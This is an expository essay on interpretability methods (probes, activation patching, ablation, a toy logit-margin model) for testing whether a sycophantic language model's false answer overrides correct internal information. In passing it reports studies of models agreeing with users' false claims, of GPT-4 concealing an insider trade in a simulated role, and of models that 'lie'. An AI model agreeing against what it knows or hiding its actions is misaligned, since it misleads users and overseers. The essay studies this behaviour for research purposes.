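# When a language model's false answer contradicts its internal information: testing whether that information was used

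## A false answer with the correct one inside: the question and the tools

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Such models often give false answers. Over the past few years, researchers have found many cases in which the numbers a model computes internally carry the correct answer while its text gives a false one, so a false answer doesn't always mean that the model never learned the fact or failed to work it out. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's output from its internal computation, has tools for finding out how the model came to give the false answer in these cases.

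Suppose a user insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the model agrees. The same model correctly answers "Canberra" when a user simply asks for the capital. A researcher records the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing the prompt, and applies a probe, a small classifier trained to tell true statements from false ones. The probe classifies the user's statement as false, so the activations hold contrary information, meaning information that favours the correct answer on a run where the model gives a false one. Did some later step of the computation use this information but override it, or did nothing in the model use it?

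The example comes from Pandey (2026), *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, which calls the two possibilities "registered-but-overridden" and "blind agreement". In Pandey's version of blind agreement, the model does not distinguish the user's correct beliefs from the incorrect ones at all. Pandey concludes from twelve open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, that the model registers the error and agrees anyway. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a different mechanism in three smaller open-weight models, where the user's opinion enters the computation early and causes the model to retrieve the wrong answer. If this fully explains the agreement, there may be little for the model to override. Both papers are recent preprints, and the disagreement is unresolved.

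Researchers usually classify the Sydney case as sycophancy, and they try to separate it from cases where the model lacks the correct answer. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts a reply as sycophantic agreement when it echoes a false claim, and analyses only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) applies a similar filter, keeping a fact only if a judge model accepts the true version and rejects the false one.

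Passing such a filter does not guarantee that the correct answer is still inside the model under pressure. In *Not Just RLHF* (2026), a simulated jury of named peers pressed a model towards wrong answers on four-option questions. A probe fitted on unpressured runs then picked the correct option only 19% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. That figure comes from the last layer, where activations largely follow the answer the model is about to give, so earlier layers may well still have encoded the correct option. Still, the Sydney example assumes a probe result that an actual experiment has to obtain.

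Whether a model's false answer is more like a lie or a mistake depends partly on whether the model used the contrary information. A liar who knows that the capital of Australia is Canberra uses that knowledge in choosing to say "Sydney", while someone who is mistaken does not. If no part of the model used the contrary information, the answer looks more like a mistake, even though an observer with a probe could have corrected it. It is also unclear whether a model swayed by a user's false claim is deferring to the user or giving the claim too much weight as evidence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) holds a false statement fixed and varies who makes it, on the reasoning that if other sources sway the model as the user does, at least part of the effect is ordinary updating on whatever the prompt contains.

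The remedy differs as well. If the answer already depends on the contrary information, an engineer can try to strengthen that influence. If nothing depends on the information, the engineer has the harder job of first connecting it to the output. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a probe did well but attempts at repair had limited success. The researchers ran Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 clinical vignettes, and the model flagged 65 of the 144 that described hazards, or 45%. A probe on its activations separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982, which means that a randomly chosen hazardous case outscored a randomly chosen benign one about 98% of the time. The paper reports a "53-percentage-point gap" between these two figures, but they measure different things, so subtracting one from the other is not meaningful. The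 researchers then added to the activations a direction that separated caught hazards from missed ones. At the highest strength, this corrected 19 of 79 misses but turned 4 of 65 correct detections into misses. Three other methods, one of them tested on a second model, did worse on balance.

The experiment leaves open whether the model used the information the probe found. The probe worked on activations averaged over the whole input, while the intervention changed only the last position, so the researchers may have intervened in the wrong place. To see why position matters, one needs a rough picture of how the model works.

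### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a teaching tool for these methods, reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which refines them. Llama-3.1-8B, which researchers often test, has 32 layers.

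At each token position, a layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. If *h*ₗ is the stream after layer *l*, then *h*ₗ₊₁ = *h*ₗ + (output of layer *l* + 1). Because layers add to the stream rather than replace it, a signal that an early layer writes in the Sydney case, such as "this statement is false", can stay there to the end even if no later component responds to it.

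Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. Attention heads move information only from earlier token positions to later ones, so a head at the last token can use information from the position of "Sydney". The models Pandey examined have between 208 and 5,120 of these heads. The MLP block transforms the vector at each position without access to the others. The model computes the next token at the last position, so information at an earlier position can affect that token only if attention heads move it there.

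After the last layer, the unembedding step converts *h*, the final vector at the last position, into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. Each token *t* has a vector *u*ₜ, and its logit is the dot product *u*ₜ · *h*. The logit margin is the correct answer's logit minus the false answer's. If each city name is a single token, the margin in the Sydney case is (*u*_Canberra − *u*_Sydney) · *h*, and a negative value means that the model favours Sydney. Most experiments use prompts for which one token settles the answer, typically "Yes", "No" or the letter of an option. This keeps the margin well defined, but as a result much less is known about answers that run to several sentences.

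The model still has to pick a token. Greedy decoding picks the one with the highest logit, while sampling converts the logits into probabilities and draws a token according to them. Suppose the correct answer's logit is 1 below the false answer's, and all other tokens have negligible probability. Greedy decoding then always gives the false answer, while sampling gives the correct one about 27% of the time.

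Greedy choice can therefore hide correct information that is present in the output scores. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered YES to all 1,200. The YES logit was always higher than the NO logit, but when a valid conclusion was compared with an invalid one, the gap was larger for the valid conclusion about 89% of the time. Changing only the size of the gap required for a YES answer raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, without a probe.

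### Four tools

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property, such as the truth of a statement, from a model's activations. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) uses a typical probe, a logistic regression σ(*w* · *h* + *b*) that the researchers fitted once and then froze, without changing the language model. On yes/no questions about cause and effect, the probe recovered the right answer about 97% of the time, while the model's own output was right about 50% of the time. A probe can test whether a property is decodable, meaning that a classifier can recover it from these activations.

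The logit lens needs no training. It applies the unembedding step to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, as though the model had to answer at that point, and shows which token scores highest there. It misses any information that is not yet reflected in the token scores, including information that later layers use.

Activation patching changes the computation to test whether the output depends on what differs between two runs at a given point. The researcher runs the model on two similar prompts, such as a neutral question about Australia's capital and the same question with the user insisting on Sydney, then repeats the second run with one activation copied in from the first. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the direction of copying matters, because an activation from the neutral run may be enough to restore "Canberra"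 under pressure without being necessary for "Canberra" in the neutral run, or necessary without being enough.

Ablation removes information instead of exchanging it. The researcher sets a component's output to zero or to its average over many prompts, or deletes a single direction from the activations, then checks whether the model's output changes. Ablation is less precise than patching because a component's output usually carries several kinds of information, which are all removed at once. It can also understate a component's importance, because, as Heimersheim and Nanda describe, backup heads can take over when a researcher disables the head that normally performs the task.

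The tools can give different results for the same run. When Chen and colleagues applied the logit lens to Llama-3.1-8B, they saw no clear preference among the answer options until after layer 16. But when they patched the residual stream at the last token, they found that the user's opinion was already influencing the eventual answer from around layer 12.

### Decodable does not mean used

A probe can show that a model contains a piece of information, and perhaps that the information is easy to extract, but not that the model uses it. Similarly, a visitor who opens a diary may find an accurate and legible account of a certain day, but that doesn't show that anyone in the household has ever read the entry or that it has affected what they do.

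A probe may also detect something other than what it was trained to find. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical categories that succeeds mainly because the activations identify the word, and particular words tend to belong to particular categories. A probe for truth could similarly pick up how familiar a statement is, since false statements about capitals are rarer in ordinary text than true ones. Testing the probe on new kinds of statement reduces this worry, but it doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds.

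How accurately a probe can decode information from a model may not match how much that information affects the model's output, and the clearest demonstration comes from image models. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in the final layer of vision transformers that count objects, a probe recovered the count accurately from the positions showing the objects, but patching those positions no longer affected the prediction. This is partly because hardly any attention remains at that depth to carry the information to other positions. In the middle layers, patching changed predictions at positions where probes recovered little about the count. For text, *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) recounts experiments that erased grammatical information, such as parts of speech, from a model's activations and then measured its performance. Erasing information that could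 be decoded accurately did not always have a large effect.

Philosophers and neuroscientists face the same problem when they study brains. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) separates four claims about an internal state: that it carries information, that the information is relevant to the task, that the system could use it in that format, and that the system does use it. A successful probe on the Sydney prompt supports the first three if a simple classifier is a fair stand-in for what the rest of the model can do, but testing the fourth requires an intervention.

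Information counts as read when changing it alone changes the model's output or its scores. Changing it alone is difficult. Swapping the whole residual stream at one position replaces the contrary information along with the user's opinion and everything else in the vector, so we can't tell from a changed answer which of them mattered. Pushing the activations along a direction that a probe has found is more selective, but it may create a signal stronger than any the model produces by itself. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) cautions that a successful push of this kind does not establish what the unmodified model was computing.

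For the Sydney prompt, the ideal experiment would alter only the contrary information, leaving the user's insistence in place, and measure the logit margin between Canberra and Sydney. If the margin stayed the same and no backup component had compensated, this answer did not depend on the information. If the margin changed, the model had used the information. The direction of the change would show whether the information had favoured Canberra but been outweighed, or had helped produce the answer Sydney.

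## Six ways the same false answer can come about

A model that samples its tokens can produce "Sydney" even though its scores favour "Canberra". In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) calls the mistake of treating such an output as the model's preference "selection misattribution", and argues that researchers should go by the order of the scores instead. In one of Shkolnikov's examples, GPT-4, playing an investment manager, traded on an insider tip and then kept quiet about it. The experimenters recorded sampled replies, so we can't tell from the replies alone whether the scores favoured concealment. We can rule out this kind of accident by checking the logit margin. From here on, the margin in the Sydney example is negative, meaning that the scores favour "Sydney". The answer could still have come about in at least six ways.

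### The six histories

The correct information may be *absent*. The model never learned that Canberra is the capital, or can't retrieve it, so it would do no better if the user asked a plain question. The usual filter on unpressured answers excludes most such cases. Chen and colleagues made their filter stricter by also swapping the letters and the texts of the answer options and requiring the model to follow the correct text each time. This removes questions where the model had only memorised a letter.

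The information is *pre-empted* if it would have formed in response to a plain question, but something in the prompt prevented it from forming on this run. The term comes from the literature on causation. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives the example of Alice, whose gender prevents a credit check, so her credit never affects the decision. In the Sydney case, the user's claim might steer retrieval towards Sydney before the model has retrieved Canberra. Chen and colleagues' findings on stated opinions fit this description. The attention heads that retrieve the answer strongly encoded the correct option on plain runs, but the user's wrong option on pressured runs.

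The information is *unread* if it is present on this run but none of the model's output depends on it. *Causal Tongue-Tie* reports what may be a case of this, in which a probe did far better than the models' own yes/no replies. The gap appeared in models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

The information may also be *read elsewhere*, affecting some other behaviour of the model but not this answer. For example, a signal that the user's claim is false might not affect the score for "Sydney" but might make the model more likely to mention Canberra two sentences later. Pandey found that silencing a small set of heads that carry an error signal in Gemma-2-2B raised the rate of agreement with false claims from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on factual statements went from 69% to 70%. A researcher who measured only factual accuracy might have concluded that nothing depended on these heads.

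The information is *outweighed* if it pushes the model towards answering "Canberra" but a stronger influence, here the user's insistence, leads it to answer "Sydney". It is *inverted* if the model uses it to pick the false answer. In that case, if the same internal signal had marked Sydney as correct, the model would have answered "Canberra".

Inversion requires the model to use the correct answer to avoid giving it. A model told to give a wrong answer about Australia's capital has to do this to be wrong reliably. But if the prompt tells it to answer "Sydney", it can comply without using any information about the capital, much like the person in Shkolnikov's paper who reads out a misleading script. Avoiding the correct answer leaves only one choice when there are two options, but when there are four, something else must select among the remaining three.

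### What "overridden" can mean

People often describe such cases by saying that the model knew the truth and was overridden. This description covers both outweighed and inverted information, since in both the model read the information and answered against it. Outweighed information favors the true answer but has less influence than whatever favors the false one, so removing it would not make the model more accurate. When information is inverted, the model uses it to arrive at the opposite answer, so the error depends on the information being correct.

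Chen and colleagues may have found both patterns in the same heads. When the user only expressed doubt, asking "Are you sure?", several heads strongly encoded the model's original correct answer and appeared to suppress it. Restoring these heads' earlier outputs moved the model back towards the correct answer. When the user proposed a specific wrong answer, restoring them moved the model further from the correct answer, which suggests that in this case the heads had been moving the model towards it.

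Some papers use "overridden" more loosely, without showing that the model read the correct information. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) swapped activations at a critical layer between plain runs and runs in which the user stated an opinion. Inserting plain-run activations into the opinion runs reduced sycophancy, and the reverse swap induced it. But each swap replaced both the user's influence and any contrary information, so pre-emption could produce the same results.

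*Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) reports that probes on reasoning models were better at detecting points where the reasoning turned towards agreement with the user than points where it turned towards the correct answer. The difference was 3 to 6 percentage points in three models and 13.5 in a fourth. To explain this, the paper hypothesises that the model must actively suppress its knowledge in order to agree, and that this leaves a trace. But the user's opinion could also leave a trace, even in a model that had no correct information to suppress.

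### A toy model

A toy model can make the differences between the histories exact. It is an illustration and does not describe any real network. Let

*m* = *w* · *t* + *p*

where *m* is the logit margin between Canberra and Sydney, *t* is the internal truth signal, *w* is how strongly the output reads that signal, and *p* is the push from the user's pressure. The signal is +1 when the activations mark Canberra as correct and 0 when they carry no information either way. A negative *m* gives the false answer. With a plain question, *w* = 1, *t* = +1 and *p* = 0, so *m* = +1 and the model answers "Canberra".

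Adding the two influences is a reasonable simplification because, as Heimersheim and Nanda explain, whatever a component adds to the residual stream also adds to the logit difference, apart from the effect of normalisation. The simplification fails when a component's output depends on how large the difference already is.

Suppose first that the information is unread, with *w* = 0 and *p* = −2. The margin is −2. Removing the truth signal (setting *t* to 0) or reversing it (setting *t* to −1) leaves the margin at −2, because the signal is multiplied by zero.

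If the information is outweighed, with *w* = 1 and *p* = −2, the margin is 1 − 2 = −1. Removing the signal lowers it to −2 and reversing the signal lowers it to −3, so both push the margin further toward the false answer. Removing the pressure instead raises the margin to +1, and the model answers "Canberra".

Suppose an instruction to lie inverts the information, setting *w* to −1, and there is no other pressure, so *p* = 0. The margin is again −1. Removing the signal now raises the margin to 0, so the model has no preference between the two cities. Reversing the signal raises it to +1, so the model gives the correct answer while still following the instruction to lie.

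These differences affect whether strengthening the truth signal fixes the answer. Tripling *t* raises the margin from −1 to +1 if the information was outweighed, lowers it from −1 to −3 if the information was inverted, and leaves it at −2 if the information was unread.

In pre-emption, the pressure also prevents the signal from forming, so *t* = 0. With *w* = 1 and *p* = −2 as before, the margin *m* is −2. Inserting the signal from an unpressured run raises the margin to −1. The model still answers "Sydney", but the change shows that the signal would have affected the output if it had formed. If *w* were 0, inserting the signal would have no effect. If the information were absent, the unpressured run would have no signal to insert.

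To represent information that is read elsewhere, the toy model needs a second output, such as the score for adding a remark about Canberra. Let this output be *n* = *v* · *t*, where *v* = 1 is how strongly the signal *t* affects it. Then *n* is +1 normally, 0 when a researcher removes the signal, and −1 when the researcher reverses it. The margin for the answer stays at −2 in all three cases.

If the information is unread whether or not the user insists, *w* is zero in both cases. Removing the pressure then gives a margin of 0, and the model should favor neither city. But it answers the plain question correctly, so either some other route produces that answer or the pressure sets *w* to zero.

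*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes something close to the second possibility. In four families of open-weight models, the researchers found a few attention heads in the middle layers that copy whichever answer option they attend to. A persuasive passage makes these heads attend to the wrong option. For one head in Llama-3, the researchers restored only the attention pattern from the run without the passage. This raised the probability of the correct option by about 42 percentage points on average, compared with 47 points when they restored the head's whole output.

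Probes could still distinguish the correct option from the promoted one in the activations that these heads use as input, although such a probe may detect which option the passage promoted rather than which one is true. If the correct information does survive there, it is present but unread at the position of the correct option, and it may never reach the last position, where the model produces its answer.

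The table gives the toy model's predictions for each history. All the numbers after the third column are values of *m*.

| History | *w*, *t*, *p* | Can a probe find the correct answer? | Margin | Remove *t* | Reverse *t* | Insert *t* from an unpressured run | Remove the pressure or the instruction to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 1, 0, −2 | No | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Pre-empted | 1, 0, −2 | No | −2 | −2 | −2 | −1 | +1 |
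| Unread | 0, +1, −2 | Yes | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 0, or +1 if the pressure had set *w* to 0 |
| Read elsewhere | 0, +1, −2 | Yes | −2 | −2, but another output changes | −2, but another output changes | −2 | 0, or +1 if the pressure had set *w* to 0 |
| Outweighed | 1, +1, −2 | Yes | −1 | −2 | −3 | −1 | +1 |
| Inverted | −1, +1, 0 | Yes | −1 | 0 | +1 | −1 | +1 |

The sizes of these numbers are arbitrary, and only the direction of each change applies to a real model. A real model may also be biased toward one answer where the table shows 0, for instance because Sydney appears more often in its training data.

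### What probes and changed answers miss

A probe works equally well on unread, outweighed and inverted information, because *t* is +1 in all three. A more accurate probe wouldn't distinguish them, because they differ in *w*. Oliver's Notes' *Represented vs. Expressed Knowledge* lists several reasons why an internal signal may favour the right answer while the output does not. For example, a later component may suppress the answer, or no component may carry it to the output. Ablating the suspected component helps to tell these two apart, because the answer's score should rise if that component was suppressing it.

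Counting changed answers isn't enough either. In the toy model, the answer stays "Sydney" when a researcher removes or reverses the information, whether that information was unread or outweighed. Only the margin differs between the two cases. *w* can also be nonzero on runs where the model answers correctly with or without the signal. If the prompt favours Canberra, with *p* = +2 and *w* = 1, removing the signal only lowers the margin from 3 to 2.

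*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) removed information about correctness from models' activations and found that only 1.5% of their predictions changed, or 5.5% on problems that most of the models could solve. The paper calls this information "epiphenomenal", meaning roughly that it is present but has no effect on the models' answers. That may be right, but we would also expect few changes if the models used the information and it rarely determined their answers.

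Heimersheim and Nanda recommend the logit difference for this reason. Many components usually contribute to an answer, and a measure that registers only changed answers can miss important ones because none of them crosses the threshold alone. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) likewise prefers the fractional change in the logit difference to the share of predictions that flip. Chen and colleagues use a similar measure,

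(*m*_patched − *m*_pressured) / (*m*_plain − *m*_pressured)

which is 0 if an intervention recovers none of the difference between the pressured and the plain run, and 1 if it recovers all of it. If the information in the toy model is outweighed, removing it scores (−2 + 1) / (1 + 1) = −0.5. The negative value shows that the information had been helping the correct answer.

Margins can also mislead, because they rise whether the correct answer's score goes up or the false answer's score goes down. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that an intervention can lower the false answer's score simply by damaging the model. *Not Just RLHF* reports an experiment that held 100 features of the activations at their average values from unpressured runs. This reduced the probability of the wrong answer that the simulated jury had promoted by 21.9 percentage points, but raised the probability of the correct answer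 by only 3.5 points. Most of the difference went to the other two wrong options.

General damage to the model is especially easy to confuse with removing inverted information, because both can move a negative margin towards zero. Reversing the signal is a better test, since damage alone should not push the margin well past zero in favour of the correct answer.

The choice of runs also matters. When Pandey's intervention raised agreement from 28% to 81%, the added cases were ones where the model had previously resisted the user. They show that the heads had been helping the model resist in those cases, but not what the heads were doing in the 28% of cases where it already agreed, because an answer that is already false cannot flip to false. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that interventions along directions associated with truth had a positive effect on average but very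 little effect where the model had initially favoured the wrong answer. One possible explanation is that *w* is smaller on the runs that go wrong. This is a reason to check the cases where the model already agreed separately from the rest.

### When no change is not enough

If an intervention leaves the margin unchanged, the information may still have been read, because backup components can compensate. Pandey reports that ablating the shared heads had a clear effect in small models but not at 70 billion parameters, and attributes this to redundancy, which *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes as common in neural networks. But compensation is often only partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup components made up for about 70% of the lost effect. With that much compensation, removing the signal in the toy model's outweighed case would lower the margin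 from −1 to −1.3 instead of −2. Measuring the margin would show this small drop, but counting changed answers would miss the effect even without backup components.

The truth signal's effects can also cancel out. If one route from the signal to the output has a weight of +1 and another has a weight of −1, the total *w* is 0. Removing the signal altogether leaves the margin unchanged, even though both routes carry it. A researcher has to intervene on one route at a time to detect this.

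### When the truth signal itself changes

So far, *t* has been either +1 or 0 before any intervention, but pressure might also make it −1, so that the activations mark Sydney as correct. *Not Just RLHF* distinguishes a substituted signal from a degraded one, which should bring the probe's accuracy down towards chance but no lower. When the researchers presented the jury's arguments as the model's own earlier replies, the probe picked the correct option only 1.5% of the time. Accuracy that far below chance suggests substitution, although this figure, like the earlier 19%, comes from the last layer and may mostly reflect the answer the model is about to give.

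*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* concludes that factual sycophancy is part of a broader tendency to revise answers in response to information in the prompt. The user's claim could cause such a revision by changing *t*, or by adding to *p* without changing *t*.

A substituted signal is a form of pre-emption, but removing or reversing the signal cannot distinguish it from inversion. Let *t* = −1, *w* = 1 and *p* = 0. The margin is −1, and it becomes 0 when the signal is removed and +1 when it is reversed. A model that represents Canberra as correct but follows an instruction to lie gives the same three margins. A probe can distinguish the two models if it works reliably under pressure, because it would show Sydney marked as correct in the model with the substituted signal and Canberra in the other. Inserting the truth signal from an unpressured run also distinguishes them. This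 changes the answer to "Canberra" in the model with the substituted signal but has no effect on the other, whose truth signal was already correct.

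## Showing that the correct information is there, and whether it reaches the output scores

A probe can help distinguish these histories only if it works on the runs where the model prefers the false answer. Researchers usually report a probe's accuracy over all runs, and when the model is mostly right, the runs where it is wrong barely affect that average.

Villuri and colleagues gave their 1,200 logic questions to the larger Qwen3-4B, which answered 93.2% correctly. A probe that detected only which answer the model was about to give would also have scored 93.2%, and would have been wrong whenever the model was. The researchers' probe scored only slightly higher overall, at 95.0%, but it was right on 63.4% of the 82 questions that the model got wrong. It therefore detected more than the upcoming answer, although it did only moderately better than guessing on those questions.

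Looking only at failed runs can also mislead a researcher. Qwen3-0.6B, the smaller model that answered YES to every question, made all 600 of its errors on invalid conclusions, so a probe that labelled everything invalid would score 100% on those errors. A probe that marked every claim from an insistent user as false would also score 100% on prompts like the Sydney one. The researcher therefore also needs prompts in which the user insists on something true, and the probe has to distinguish these from prompts in which the user insists on something false.

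The usual measure of how well a score separates two groups is the AUC, the same measure as the AUROC in the clinical example. If *s*₊ is the score of a random item from the group that should score higher, and *s*₋ is the score of a random item from the other group, then

AUC = P(*s*₊ > *s*₋) + ½ P(*s*₊ = *s*₋)

The AUC ranges from 0, when every pair is in the wrong order, to 1, when every pair is in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5. Suppose a model's YES logit exceeds its NO logit by 5 and 3 on two valid conclusions, and by 4 and 1 on two invalid ones. Three of the four valid–invalid pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. But the model answers YES to all four, so its accuracy is only 50%. Subtracting 2 from every gap leaves the order and the AUC unchanged, but the model would then answer NO to the second invalid conclusion, and its accuracy would rise to 75%.

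### Checking what the probe has found

Splitting the questions at random puts near-copies of the training questions in the test set, so holding out whole types of question is safer. Villuri and colleagues used 30 argument structures, each written out for 20 topics. They trained the probe on 29 structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every structure, using only the training structures to choose which layer to probe. For the 0.6B model, the AUC was 0.964, and no single structure fell below 0.90.

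Transfer between very different tasks is much weaker. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes to detect a model's errors on each of ten datasets, including trivia, arithmetic and film reviews, and tested them on the others. Most of the AUCs were above 0.5, but the probes rarely did better than a score computed from the model's output logits. The exceptions were mostly pairs of tasks that needed similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. The researchers also counted an AUC of 0.3 as 0.7, because a reversed signal still carries information. This is too generous for our purposes, because someone using a probe to decide whether a model represents Canberra as correct has to know in advance whether a high score means correct or incorrect.

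But poor transfer does not show that the information is missing. One test in *Causal Tongue-Tie* left two related question types out of the probe's training. On one of those types, the probe was right 8% of the time, while the model answered every question correctly.

Activations have thousands of dimensions, so a probe can fit almost any labels. Researchers can measure how much this flexibility raises a probe's score by training a second probe on random labels. *Causal Tongue-Tie* assigned a random label to each type of cause–effect pair, and these control probes still scored between 64% and 69%. They beat the 50% expected from guessing at least partly because 13 of the 31 types appeared in both the training and the test data, so a probe could reuse labels it had memorised. The probes trained on the real labels scored 30 to 36 percentage points higher than the controls, which is a substantial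 margin but smaller than their lead of nearly 50 points over guessing.

The wording of a question may also reveal the answer, in which case a classifier that sees only the text should do about as well as the probe. In the logic task, word overlap between conclusion and premises gave an AUC of 0.759, and a classifier using a separate text-encoding model reached 0.642. The probe still reached 0.90 on 73 invalid conclusions that rearranged essentially the same words as the valid ones. Its AUC was no higher than 0.60 in the first few layers and levelled off only around layer 16, which suggests that the model computes the verdict and that the probe is not just detecting words.

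However, the model may be computing something simpler than validity. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, leaving nothing in the prompt to settle whether the conclusion followed, a probe still scored 0.817, compared with 0.962 with the premises. Without premises, it scored 0.933 on negated conclusions, presumably because they sounded implausible, but only 0.592 on conclusions that swapped who did what to whom, compared with 0.915 with the premises. The probe's overall score therefore reflects both the argument's validity and the conclusion's plausibility.

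A stricter test uses questions whose wording points to the wrong label. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) did this for what a user's request requires, such as looking something up or changing a record, rather than for truth. One of its 220 misleading requests mentions a report titled "Current Stock", which suggests a live inventory check, but the number the user wants is already in the request. On this set, probes on four open-weight models beat the best text-only classifier by 20 to 24 percentage points. For capitals, a researcher could choose countries whose best-known city is not the capital, so that a probe for familiarity would give the wrong answer.

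### A gap on questions that contradict common sense

*Causal Tongue-Tie* applied several of these controls to 80 questions whose stated evidence contradicts common sense. For example, a prompt may describe a world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. The researchers fitted the probe only on questions where the evidence agreed with common sense, so it could not succeed on the test questions by learning common sense. The probe was at least 96.9% accurate in every model, while the models' yes/no answers were between 35% and 52.5% accurate.

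The researchers also paired each question with a version that swapped cause and effect but kept most of the wording, and required the probe's output to reverse. Reading the activations along random directions instead of the fitted one gave 55% to 66% accuracy.

But swapping cause and effect also changes the form of the question, and the researchers acknowledge that the original labels partly track this form. They therefore wrote stricter questions, some of which describe two events that occur together only because of a common cause. On the stricter questions, the probe was right every time for Qwen2.5-14B, but so were the model's answers. These best-controlled questions support the claim that the model encodes causal direction, but they show no gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's. The probe was also sensitive to phrasing. Its accuracy averaged 67% when the researchers fitted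 it on one of five phrasings and tested it on the other four.

The models' answers are harder to interpret than the probe. Common sense is wrong on all 80 questions, so a model that always followed it would score 0%. Accuracy near 50% looks more like guessing, or giving the same answer to every question, than like the reversion to common sense that the paper describes. Two of the models answered yes every time and scored 47.5%, the share of questions for which yes was correct. That score is well inside the range the paper reports, although the paper argues that constant answering would not produce such low accuracies. Qwen2.5-32B leaned toward no, answering yes only 19% of the time.

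At least some of the gap may therefore come from a misplaced cutoff between yes and no. When the researchers recalibrated Qwen2.5-7B's yes/no scores on a related question, a single cutoff perfectly separated the items they used for calibration. They treat this as an artifact of the fitting method, but a misplaced cutoff would produce the same result.

Some evidence suggests that the information can reach the output. Qwen2.5-7B was right 17.5% of the time when asked directly whether one thing caused another, with "yes" always the correct answer. It was right every time when choosing between two arrows, one pointing from cause to effect and the other from effect to cause. The correct arrow appears to have always been option A, so a preference for A could have helped. That preference can't be the whole explanation, because the model scored only 37.5% when option A was "Yes" and option B was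 "No".

The researchers also deleted, from the activations of Qwen2.5-7B's last layer, the direction that distinguishes the two questions in each pair. On 30 pairs that agreed with common sense, this removed 96% of the difference between the model's output probabilities for the two versions, while deleting a random direction had almost no effect. So the output depends on this direction for ordinary questions. The test didn't cover the questions that the model got wrong, where the same information may not be used.

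### Facts that a model recognises but does not produce

Early findings that probes were more accurate than outputs led some researchers to say that language models "lie". In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) asked whether the disagreement could arise in other ways, and sorted it into three classes: confabulation, deception and heterogeneity. In many cases, the probe did better only because it was better calibrated on uncertain answers. For example, if the output gives Sydney a probability of 51% and the probe gives it 48%, the probe is right and the output is wrong, but such a small difference doesn't show that the model knows one thing and states another. In other cases, probes and outputs each did better on different inputs, and combining them improved accuracy further.

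More recent work measures the gap with several answers to each question. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define a model's knowledge relative to a method of scoring answers. For a question *q* and a scoring method *S*, knowledge is the share of pairs in which a correct answer *a* outscores an incorrect answer *ã*:

*K* = (number of pairs with *S*(*q*, *a*) > *S*(*q*, *ã*)) / (number of pairs)

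One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Pairing each of the two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. When the researchers scored each answer by the probability that Gemma-2-9B would generate it, the correct answer scored higher in three pairs. When they asked the model whether each answer was correct and used the probability of "True" as the score, the correct answer scored higher in five pairs, and when they used a probe, it scored higher in all eight.

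The full study covered about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct answer if it was not among them. They trained the probe mostly on questions the model could answer, so that the probe would learn to recognise correct answers when the model had relevant knowledge. On average, *K* was 40% higher for the probe than for the best output-based score. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama-3-8B. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts.

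A preference for particular answers could explain some of this gap. "BMW" might score highly because it is a common answer to questions about B58, and this could outweigh correct information that did reach the scores. A constant preference, such as always favouring YES, can't explain the gap, because *K* compares answers to the same question, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change their order. The definition of hidden knowledge requires the probe to beat every possible output-based score, but the study tested only three. Asking the model to judge an answer was the best of these in every comparison, so a better way of asking might narrow the gap further.

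A more basic difficulty in applying the result to false answers is that, to score "Volvo Buses", the researchers gave the model that answer and recorded the resulting activations. The probe therefore shows that the model can recognise the correct answer when given it, but not that the information was present on the run where the model produced "BMW". Similarly, a person may recognise a name they couldn't recall. The accuracy gains were consistent with this. Choosing the answer that the probe scored highest raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7% when the model generated the candidates itself, and to 32.0% when the researchers added the correct answer to the list.

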